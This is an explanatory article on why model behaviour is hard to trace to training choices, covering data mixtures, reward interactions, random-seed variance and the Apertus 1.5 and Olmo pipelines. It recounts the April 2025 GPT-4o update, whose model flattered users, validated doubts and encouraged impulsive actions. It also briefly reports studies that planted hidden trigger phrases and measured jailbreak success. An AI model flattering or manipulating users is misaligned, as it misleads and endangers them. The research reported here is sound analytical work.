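# Opaque training pipelines: why AI model behaviour is hard to trace to its causes

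## What goes into training a model, and who can see it?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it, one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A current model has billions of them. Their values come from the training pipeline, the whole sequence of steps from collecting data to releasing the model, and no programmer chooses them. At each step the developer makes training choices, such as which data to keep, how much of each kind to use, which answers to reward and when to stop.

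When a model flatters its users or repeats a false claim, the cause often lies somewhere in the training pipeline, but few people can look for it there. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen AI companies and found that training data is among the subjects they are most opaque about.

A few developers publish nearly everything. In July 2026 a group led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS released Apertus 1.5, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's data, settings and code stage by stage, including the runs that went wrong.

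### The pipeline, step by step

Developers start by collecting data. They crawl the web, download public datasets, license archives, pay people to write examples and, increasingly, use synthetic data, which is generated by a model. The Apertus 1.5 team started from Apertus 1.0, which had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in over 1,000 languages. The team added about 4 trillion tokens for the smaller version and 2 trillion for the larger, including images and sound converted into tokens. It published the source, version and licence of each dataset. Most developers publish only broad categories. Some models fall between the two. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that outsiders could rebuild about 99% of its model's data, and that the rest is a single commercially licensed corpus.

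Filtering comes next, because raw web data contains spam, private details and pages whose owners refuse to let AI developers use them. A small difference in a filtering rule can greatly change how much data remains. The Apertus team compared two ways of respecting such refusals in one large collection of web pages with images. Keeping only websites listed in an existing database of permissions would have discarded about 96% of the collection, while dropping only the sites on an exclusion list removed about 2%. For multilingual web text, the team kept the 10% of documents in each language that an automatic classifier rated highest.

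Deduplication, the removal of repeated items, can also go wrong. The team compared images by a compact fingerprint, but different document pages with the same layout could share a fingerprint, so the procedure deleted useful examples until the team switched it off for that kind of data. Developers commonly say that they filter and deduplicate, but the classifiers and thresholds they use usually stay in internal code.

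The data mixture is the share of training given to each source. Some developers set it by hand. Others train many small models on different mixtures and use the results to predict a good mixture for the large model. The text mixture for Apertus 1.5 has sixteen components, and their shares change during training. One collection of educational web pages falls from 47.5% of the text to 20.5%, while a code collection rises from 5.3% to 15.1%. To decide whether to add a new source, Xu and colleagues ran ablations, which means retraining with one ingredient removed or changed to measure its effect. They trained a small model, replaced 30% of the data in the last phase of training with the new source, and checked whether test scores improved.

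The American non-profit Ai2 is similarly open about its Olmo 3 model. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Ai2 says it cut a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens to a mixture of 5.9 trillion. *Olmo 3* (2025) also breaks down the 100-billion-token mixture for the next stage by source. Developers of leading closed models almost never publish these proportions, though they presumably record them.

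In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text or other data. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss, which is the measure of error. Developers control this process through hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before a training run. One example is the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model was trained in three main phases of 806 billion, 2.8 trillion and 403 billion tokens, and then in a further phase so that it could handle documents of up to 262,144 tokens.

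Some of the choices at this stage had little to do with the model itself. The team halved the larger version's training to free computers for its next project. Others were mistakes. The team doubled the smaller model's learning rate because small-scale ablations had favoured it, but the full-size run turned out badly and the team discarded it. Developers of downloadable models often publish some hyperparameters, but they normally keep failed runs and the reasons for abandoning them internal, if they record them at all.

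After pre-training, a model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Later stages, called post-training, make it a better one by shaping how it responds. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses. For Apertus 1.5, the text part of this stage has 3.7 million examples from 32 sources, and the team lists them all. Other models wrote or rewrote many of the responses, among them versions of Qwen, Kimi, Gemma and MiniMax. Anyone can download the weights of those models, but their developers have not released the full training data. Even a very well documented pipeline therefore includes material from pipelines that outsiders cannot inspect.

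The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The Apertus team used 349,300 prompts and based the rewards on checks that a program could run. A mathematical answer had to match the known solution, code had to pass every test, and a response to a prompt with formatting instructions had to follow them. The smaller model then went through two more stages. In one, another company's model judged which answers were more helpful. In the other, a judge model commented on answers using a published charter of values.

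Commercial developers combine less tangible rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer. OpenAI published the post in response to an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o markedly more flattering. The company had just added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It explained that the relative weights of the rewards shape the model's final behaviour, but it gave no figures for them.

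Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments, and developers have to choose among them. The Apertus 1.5 team tested checkpoints on documents of various lengths and carried the best one forward, which came after 4,200 steps of one stage for the smaller model and 2,700 for the larger. A released model can also combine several runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a 7-billion-weight model whose weights are the average of three checkpoints, from runs on the same data sample in different orders. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a release that includes checkpoints from every major stage, which is rare.

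Human impressions also affect the choice of model. OpenAI's staff talk to each candidate model in what they call "vibe checks". Before the April 2025 update, some testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because test scores and user reactions were good. It is much harder to keep a usable record of how several people weighed such a feeling against the test scores than to record the scores themselves.

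The last choices do not change the weights. A system prompt is text that the developer or deployer (an organisation that uses a model built by someone else) places before the user's message. The default prompt for Apertus 1.5 is short and gives the model's name and the kinds of input it accepts. Willison (2026) quotes a longer one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which includes an account of events in June 2026 that happened too late to be in the training data. System prompts can change behaviour quickly. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the flattery while it prepared to withdraw the update.

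Developers add safeguards and access rules when they release a model. Anthropic explains in its system card (a developer's published account of a model and its tests) that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable, the version for general access, blocks certain risky requests that Mythos will answer for vetted users. Only some developers publish their system prompts. A user who sees a refusal may be unable to tell whether it comes from training or from a filter around the model.

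### The pipeline as a formula

Leaving out the system prompt and the safeguards, the whole process fits in one line:

weights = A(D, w, h, r)

A is the training procedure, D is the filtered datasets, and w is their weighting, or data mixture (not the model's weights, which are on the left). The letter h covers the hyperparameters and rewards, including when to stop training, and r covers random events, including the starting values of new weights, the order in which examples arrive, and which responses the model writes during reinforcement learning.

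A random seed is the starting number that fixes a training run's random events. It makes much of the run repeatable, though not always all of it. In some reinforcement learning set-ups, responses enter training as the machines finish them. Xu and colleagues noticed in one experiment that the first steps collected the fastest responses and then the slowest, so hardware timing influenced what the model trained on and when.

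Because training happens in stages, the formula applies repeatedly, with the output of one stage as an input to the next:

weightsₖ = Aₖ(weightsₖ₋₁, Dₖ, wₖ, hₖ, rₖ)

The smaller Apertus 1.5 model started from the weights of Apertus 1.0 and went through nine training stages, four of continued pre-training and five of post-training. Each stage has its own data, mixture, settings and random events. To rerun only the last stage, a researcher needs the intermediate checkpoint from the stage before it.

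In discussions of training history, "unobserved parameters" means the unseen inputs on the right-hand side of the formula (D, w, h and r), not the billions of numbers on the left, which are the model's weights. A company can publish all of a model's weights and still leave all of those inputs unobserved.

### Three kinds of opacity

An input can be hidden for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

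Some information is known to the developer but undisclosed, such as the exact data mixture of most commercial models. Commercial secrecy, copyright disputes and security give companies reasons to withhold it. Publishing the information would solve this problem, and so would giving an auditor confidential access.

Other information is never recorded, so no disclosure rule can reveal it. Besides the learning rate problem, the Apertus team's discarded run was missing some of its text data. The data was stored in several people's personal directories, with no single list of what belonged to the corpus, so the software that launched the run found only part of it. It missed the English subsets for high-quality web text, mathematics and code. The model's text ability fell, and the team started again with the right data. Had the damage been milder, the team might not have noticed the omission, and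 an honest description of the training data would have been wrong.

A milder case occurred late in the larger model's training, when some datasets ran out and the actual mixture drifted from the target. A developer who saves only the planned proportions has no record of such a drift.

The remaining information is recorded, but it is too entangled or takes too much work to interpret, so even people with full access cannot simply read the cause of a behaviour from it. When the Apertus team applied the charter stage to the larger model, the model got worse at mathematics. The team blamed the stage and released the model without it. After the release, the researchers traced the problem to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which had been configured differently in that stage and the one before. The settings were presumably on file all along, but the team had no reason to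 suspect them.

### Who sees what

For a typical commercial model, access divides roughly as follows.

| | Developer | Deployer with downloadable weights | Deployer using a paid interface | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets and mixture (D, w) | Yes, as far as records go | Published parts only | Published parts only | Published parts only |
| Hyperparameters and rewards (h) | Yes, as far as records go | Published parts only | Published parts only | Published parts only |
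| Random events (r) | Seeds and logs, if kept | Rarely | No | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Those it kept | Rarely | No | No |
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | No | Only if downloadable |
| System prompt | Yes | Yes, and can replace it | Its own, perhaps not the provider's additions | Only if published |
| Model's responses | Yes | Yes, from a fixed copy | Yes, but the provider may change the model | Yes, through a public product |

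Both kinds of deployer can see little more of a model's training history than everyone else. Those who download the weights get a stable copy to test and examine, but not the recipe that produced it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Developers of leading closed models disclose much less about training than the developer of Apertus does. European Union law requires developers to complete a standard summary of training content, which allows a direct comparison. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists 17 trillion tokens of text for Apertus 1.5, names the large datasets individually and links to a full list. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*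 (2026) lists "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, the top range on the form. It names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and describes the rest by type, though it does identify three earlier GPT models that generated synthetic data. Anthropic's system card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 is briefer still, with two short paragraphs that describe a "proprietary mix" of web, public, private and synthetic data and then post-training towards the company's published constitution.

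The European form has no fields for mixture proportions, hyperparameters, rewards or random seeds, so a developer could complete it and disclose almost nothing about w, h or r.

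## Why is it hard to say which training choice caused a behaviour?

If a developer changes two things in a training pipeline and the new model flatters people more than the old one did, it may be impossible to say which change was responsible. Each change might have been almost harmless alone, and the flattery might come from the two together. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

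To measure an interaction, a researcher needs four models: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. If B is the behaviour, here the percentage of responses that flatter the user, then

interaction = B(both) − B(first only) − B(second only) + B(neither)

The figures in this example are invented:

| | Old reward signal | New reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 10% | 12% |
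| New data | 12% | 30% |

Each change alone raises the share of responses that flatter users from 10% to 12%. If the effects added up, the model with both changes would flatter users in 14% of its responses. It does so in 30%, so the interaction is 30 − 14 = 16 percentage points.

There is no natural way to divide those 16 points between the data and the reward. Whichever change a developer makes first adds 2 points, and the other then adds 18. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result, averages each change's contribution over all possible orders, which gives each change (2 + 18) / 2 = 10 of the 20 added points. The shares always sum to the total, which is convenient, but the equal split is a convention rather than a fact about the model. Two changes that each added 10 points without interacting would get the same split, but undoing one of them would remove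 10 points of flattery, whereas undoing either change in the table removes 18.

"The effect of the new data" can mean several things. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish between what happens when a developer removes a document, gives it slightly more weight, or replaces the whole mixture. An estimate for one does not carry over to the others. They also warn that the scores of individual documents do not add up to the effect of the whole group.

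The size of an interaction between two training changes depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. If each change alone raised the rate of flattery from 10% to 20%, and both together raised it to 40%, the interaction would be 10 percentage points, because adding the separate effects gives only 30%. Measured in ratios, there would be no interaction, because each change doubles the rate whether or not the other is present.

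### "Changing anything changes everything"

Google engineers described this problem in 2015, years before chatbots became popular. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues called it the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They applied it to a system's inputs, hyperparameters, data selection and nearly every other adjustment.

The principle is easiest to see in a simple model that predicts from features, which are measurable properties of the input. Suppose a shop predicts its ice cream sales from two thermometers that always agree. Training can put all the weight on one thermometer or half on each, and the predictions will be identical. If the weight is split evenly and the shop removes one thermometer and retrains the model, the weight on the other doubles, although that thermometer has not changed.

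Real features are often correlated, though rarely identical. Sculley and colleagues point out that when only one of two correlated features is the cause, many training methods credit both equally or pick the wrong one. The resulting model works only as long as the correlation holds.

Correlated inputs can also make an ablation misleading. If a model makes predictions from two thermometers with correlated readings, removing either one does no harm, so each looks useless, but removing both ruins the predictions. Sculley and colleagues recommend regular tests that leave out one feature at a time, to find inputs that a system can do without. In this example, those tests would suggest that both thermometers could be removed.

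Reweighting has a similar effect. Training a language model adjusts one shared set of weights to lower the average loss over all the examples. When one kind of example counts for more, the best weights change, which affects how the model handles the other examples too. The shares of a data mixture must also sum to 100%, so a developer who raises code from 5% to 15% has to cut other sources, such as web pages, by ten percentage points in total. If the model then improves at mathematics, the cause could be the added code or the reduction in web pages.

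Silently correcting an input can also make a model's predictions worse, because if the input has always been slightly wrong, the model has adjusted to the error. Sculley and colleagues based such warnings on experience with working systems and did not measure how large the effects usually are, but later experiments on language models did.

### The number of training runs

In a pipeline with 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a dataset or use a certain filter, testing each choice alone takes 20 training runs and a baseline. Testing every pair takes another 190 runs (20 × 19 / 2). Testing every combination takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs, and an exact Shapley value requires all of them. Each recipe also needs several runs with different random seeds, because the same recipe can produce models that behave differently. Real pipelines have far more than 20 choices, and many are not yes-or-no.

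Developers therefore test changes one at a time and then combine the ones that helped. With 20 changes, this produces 22 models: the baseline, 20 single-change models and the combined one. Comparing their scores shows whether the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, but not which pair or larger group of changes is responsible. The evidence needed to identify that group doesn't exist, because nobody trained models with the other combinations of changes.

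The other way to save money is to experiment on small models. A team can train hundreds of them for a fraction of the price of one large model, but this only helps if the findings also hold at full size.

### When small runs mislead

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested that assumption by training 1,050 models on 25 text collections, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights. They ranked the collections by the test scores of models with 150 million weights. For about 80% of pairs, the collection that looked better at that size was also better at 1 billion. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better with the same amount of computing. Some tests were much easier to predict than others. Tiny models were enough to rank the collections on a set of easy science questions, but on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, almost no run smaller than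 full size helped.

This is better than you would expect from Sculley and colleagues' remark that small-scale results "rarely reflect the reality at full scale". But a high percentage of correct pairs can hide a serious mistake. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), which re-analysed the same models, found that none of the smaller sizes got more than 89% of pairs right. It also considered a ranking that puts the worst collection first and misplaces nothing else. Only 24 of the 300 pairs are in the wrong order, so the ranking is 92% accurate, but a developer who trains on the top-ranked collection gets a model that scores 7.6 percentage points below the best one.

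Such failures occur partly because the best dataset can depend on the learning rate. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million weights on two versions of a web collection, the original and a more strictly deduplicated one. The original gave the better model at one learning rate, and the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. They then ranked 23 ways of preparing data, using small models and a larger model whose settings they had tuned for each dataset. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones.

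Wang and colleagues explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

change in test loss ≈ −η (g_test · g_train) + ½ η² (g_trainᵀ H g_train)

Here η is the learning rate. Each g is a gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest, on either the test text or the training text. Their product is large when the training data pushes the weights in a direction that also lowers the test loss. H describes how the test loss curves, so the last term captures the harm from overshooting. Doubling the learning rate doubles the benefit but quadruples the last term. A dataset with a larger benefit can therefore be better than another at a low learning rate but worse at a higher one.

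A very low learning rate makes the rankings more reliable by suppressing the interaction, without measuring it. The Apertus team described in the previous section had a related problem when a doubled learning rate did better in its small ablations but failed in the full-size run.

Repeated data is another cause of failure. High-quality collections are often small, so a long training run goes through them several times:

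repetitions = training tokens × share of the mixture / tokens in the collection

A short trial repeats high-quality data fewer times than a full run with the same mixture, which makes the data look more useful than it will be in the full run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed web pages with 117 million tokens of high-quality Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion weights and a budget of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 85% web pages and 15% Wikipedia, which repeats the articles about five times. In a trial with a sixteenth of that budget, the best mixture was all Wikipedia, because even that repeats the articles only twice.

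Zhou and colleagues then cut the collection to a sixteenth of its size as well, so that the trial repeated its text as many times as the full run did. This reduced the error to 10 points, but it made the predictions worse for their smallest model, with 30 million weights, probably because too little distinct text remained. Extrapolating from several trials of increasing length also worked without shrinking the collection, but four such trials together used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

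Sudden thresholds are harder to correct for. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that the amount a model learns from a fact-rich source can jump once the source's share of the training data, or the model's size, passes a critical value. A trial below the threshold makes the source look nearly worthless, and the team can't tell from the results that a larger model would learn the facts.

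### Interactions between data sources

Some researchers estimate interactions directly. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, analysed 512 very small models from an earlier project, each trained on a different mixture of the same 17 sources. They fitted a formula from the statistics of recipes, which chemists and food scientists use for blends:

predicted loss = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

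Each x is a source's share, each βᵢ is one source's contribution, and each βᵢⱼ is the interaction between two sources. The full formula has 17 single terms and 136 pair terms. The fitting method discards terms that add little, and kept 63 of the pair terms. In 51 of those, the two sources together gave a lower loss than expected from their separate contributions.

A collection of corporate emails was the best source judged by the single terms alone, while scientific papers, court opinions and computer code looked poor. But those three were valuable in combination with web text. The strongest interaction was between scientific papers and web text, at −2.62. In a mixture with 50% web text and 10% papers, this interaction lowers the predicted loss by 0.5 × 0.1 × 2.62, or about 0.13, so a developer who ranked sources one by one would have underrated the papers.

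Some pairs of sources worked against each other, such as mathematical problems and biomedical abstracts. Mao and Du suspect that these sources are redundant or compete, but the formula cannot confirm this. The coefficients also depend on the text used to measure the loss, so using different text could change which sources look good.

*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) looked for interactions between types of training data in 52 existing open models with between 70 million and 20 billion weights. It found that code and scientific or mathematical text helped more together than their separate contributions combined, while mathematics and books helped less. This evidence is correlational, and the models came from only six groups, with mixtures that varied in only a few ways.

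To check their estimates, Hamidieh and colleagues trained small models on mixtures that they predicted to be best or worst for three tests. The "best" mixture beat the "worst" every time, but in one case the "best" did worse than a mixture with equal shares of each source, and in another the "worst" did better than equal shares. They chose these mixtures using the estimates for single sources, so the experiment did not test the pairwise interactions.

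### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Rewards can also interact. The best-documented example involves GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident. For each update, OpenAI's staff often tested many small training adjustments independently, then combined them in a single model and evaluated that model for launch.

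OpenAI's candidate changes in April included better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI reported that each had looked beneficial individually. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, which could favour flattery because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together also weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

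Two changes to training could together cause a behaviour that neither would cause alone. In an invented example, the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If developers add the ratings at a weight of 0.3 and keep the primary reward at full weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.95 to 0.87. If they halve the primary reward's weight and leave out the ratings, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.4 to 0.3. If they make both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.57 to 0.55, and training reinforces it instead.

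The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. Expert testers did not name flattery as a problem, though some worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite their concerns.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff had realised something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

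OpenAI's explanation changed as its staff investigated. It first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it described several changes that "may have played a part" when combined, and called this an "early assessment". OpenAI had also seen cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Neither account gives flattery rates for models with only one of the changes, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the changes interacted. The new reward might have caused most of the flattery by itself. It could still have "looked beneficial" in its own test, because OpenAI was not testing for flattery. To find out whether the flattery came mostly from the new reward or from the interaction, OpenAI would have to measure flattery in the single-change models, retraining them if it did not keep them. After the incident, it promised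 to add a test for flattery to its launch process.

### When effects do add up

CACE can also overstate how much training choices interact. In Mao and Du's data, a formula with no interactions ranked unseen mixtures quite well. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.90 with the true order, even for models a thousand times larger than those used to fit it. Adding interactions raised the correlation to between 0.94 and 0.98. Hamidieh and colleagues found a smaller gain. On a typical test, a formula with a separate effect for each source explained 90.6% of the variation in unseen models' scores, and adding pairwise terms raised this to 91.2%.

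Other formulas predict the loss itself. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) reports errors of about 0.2% on Wikipedia text and on code for new mixtures, with the model size and training budget held fixed. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) tried a formula from the same work on 64 models with 1 billion weights and found an average error of 2.2%. This formula, known as the additive law, adds the effect of the mixture to the effect of scale. The sources within the mixture combine in a more complicated way, so accurate predictions from the law don't prove that their effects add up. The law also implies that the best mixture stays the same at every scale, which was not true in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with repeated data.

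*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that different training choices have separate effects. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments inside a single training run, for models with up to 2.7 billion weights. One experiment added invented facts, another planted a hidden trigger phrase, and another leaked test answers into the training data. They call experiments independent if adding or removing any of the others doesn't change the probability distribution of each one's outcome, in which case one run can replace ten separate runs.

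Five of the experiments repeated earlier research, and all five broadly reproduced the original results. To check whether the experiments affected one another, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data from one experiment at a time, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant effects, although the method did not suit one of the ten experiments. The experiments also barely changed the model's general ability. It answered 55.2% of a set of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without them.

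The effects of these experiments were easy to separate because together they altered only 1.8% of the training data, and most targeted quite different behaviours. But when Bordt and Pawelczyk applied the same check to similar abilities, they found interactions. Training on the answers to an easy science test raised the score on a harder one by 6.2 percentage points. They advise caution when experiments target similar behaviours or change a large part of the data.

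There is therefore good evidence that effects are nearly additive when small changes target separate behaviours, and that assuming additivity gives a good overall ranking of data mixtures. The evidence is weaker for using that assumption to identify causes, because a formula without interactions can rank mixtures well and still undervalue scientific papers, as Mao and Du's did. The evidence also comes almost entirely from pre-training, with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. None of these experiments varied the rewards used in reinforcement learning, and Hamidieh and colleagues leave open whether the same pairs of sources would help each other in post-training.

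## Can the same training recipe produce models that behave differently?

Running the same training recipe twice can produce two models that behave differently. Many sets of weights fit the training data and pass the developer's tests equally well, and random events during training determine which set the developer gets. Researchers call such a pipeline underspecified, meaning that the data and tests allow several different behaviours.

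The shop with two thermometers that always agree is a simple case. If the second thermometer breaks, a model that uses only the first keeps working, while a model that uses only the second fails. The shop could not have worked out which model it had from past sales figures.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the usual test images, the copies were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as much. A copy's score on the usual images did not usefully predict its score on the pixelated ones.

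They found the same problem in a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that differed only in some of their starting weights. The predicted probabilities of two versions matched the true diagnoses about equally well on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but one version's matched less well than the other's on a fifth type.

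### Repeated runs of language models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pre-training runs of the open Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights. Average test scores were similar across seeds, apart from two runs in which the loss had suddenly spiked. The individual answers were less consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, models of the same size from different seeds reached only about 0.5.

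Safety behaviour varies too. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They started with 75 models of 1 billion weights from the DataDecide project, three pre-trained with different seeds on each of 25 text collections. They made two versions of each model by running the same safety post-training with the examples in a different order, which gave 150 models. Then they measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 prompts, and correlated the results for every pair of models.

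| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One pre-training run, but different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pre-training data, but different pre-training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the pre-training data nor the run | 0.779 |

A new pre-training run on the same data therefore changed which prompts worked almost as much as a new run on different data. The data had more effect on the overall failure rate. By a rough estimate, it accounted for 49% of the variation, compared with 32% for the pre-training run and 19% for the post-training seed. Even so, when Chang and colleagues compared two text collections using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked the collections in the opposite order from the averages of all six models per collection.

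Some differences between models trained with the same recipe appear only after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pre-trained 278 small models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. The final pre-training losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to work out angles between lines joining cities, using examples from within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on questions that mixed the two. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Selecting models by pre-training loss would not have found most of them, since only two of the 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest loss.

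Each model had happened to form a different internal map of the cities. Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation, which raised the poor models' accuracy on the mixed questions to 28% and 27%. Copying the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. These are tiny models in an artificial world, but copying representations between models trained from different random seeds also worked in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, raising its score on a two-step reasoning test from 25.6% to 40.3%.

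Fine-tuning has its own randomness. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and data. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that a model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Part of that range comes from the random choice of words in each response rather than from training.

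In reinforcement learning, the model also trains on responses it samples at random. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two rewards, with three runs each, on a measure of whether the model's actions depend on its reasoning. The runs with the accuracy reward scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the runs with the reward for faithful reasoning scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. With only one run of each, either reward could have scored higher.

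### Where the differences come from, and what it costs to remove them

Recording a run's random seed takes almost no effort, but reusing it only selects one of the possible outcomes, which may be unusual. There is no generally good seed, either. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks and found none that was best overall, despite a common belief that 42 works better than other numbers.

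*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that test accuracy varied substantially between models with 1.3 billion weights even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Yang and Park also recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten runs. Neither the initial weights nor the data order from a good run did better than others when paired with a new counterpart. The two interact, so a good run can't be attributed to either one alone.

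Even the same seed does not guarantee the same model, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split large sums among many units, which can finish in a different order each time. The rounding errors are tiny, but Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. The effect shrinks quickly for changes made later in training.

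Chang and colleagues measured how this affects safety behaviour. They pre-trained one of their models twice more from its original seed, using the same code and data. After post-training, the average correlation between the three models in which prompts they failed on was 0.844. This was only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data and far below the 0.985 for models that shared one run, so having the seed was not enough to recreate the model's particular weaknesses.

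Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order, but this slows training. *DASH* (2026) reports that doing so in attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, and proposes a schedule that recovers some of the loss. For matrix multiplication, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports a performance loss of about 20%. It also says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the entire training system for its V4 model reproducible to the last bit.

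Reinforcement learning needs the same control over the responses that the model writes during training. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first software to provide this control cut throughput by about 61.5%, and a later version by about 34%. Developers can therefore remove numerical nondeterminism if they accept slower training. They could then repeat a run exactly, but they still wouldn't know what another seed would have produced.

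The effect of checkpoint choice is easier to control. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that test scores fluctuate between checkpoints late in a single run, so stopping slightly earlier or later can change the result. Combining several checkpoints reduces the fluctuations without changing the training.

### Hyperparameter search as a hidden cause

Developers often try a range of hyperparameters and then pick the best result or average all the results. The range they choose can affect what they find, even when nothing about the process is random.

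Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, demonstrated this with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The version used has only one best solution for given data and settings, so chance in the fitting can't explain differences between models. Bensmail used it to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. He divided the patients into training and test groups in 100 different ways and, for each division, fitted the model with 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Within a division, the patients, the preprocessing and the type of model stayed the same, and only the strength of the penalty changed.

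The 10,000 models had an average accuracy of 98.4%, and those with strong and weak regularisation differed by only 0.21 percentage points. But when Bensmail ranked the genes by their influence on the predictions, the rankings differed between the two groups. A gene called HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, but was never in the top 50 for weakly regularised models. Another gene, CCK, was in the top 50 in 2 divisions for strongly regularised models and in 87 for weakly regularised ones.

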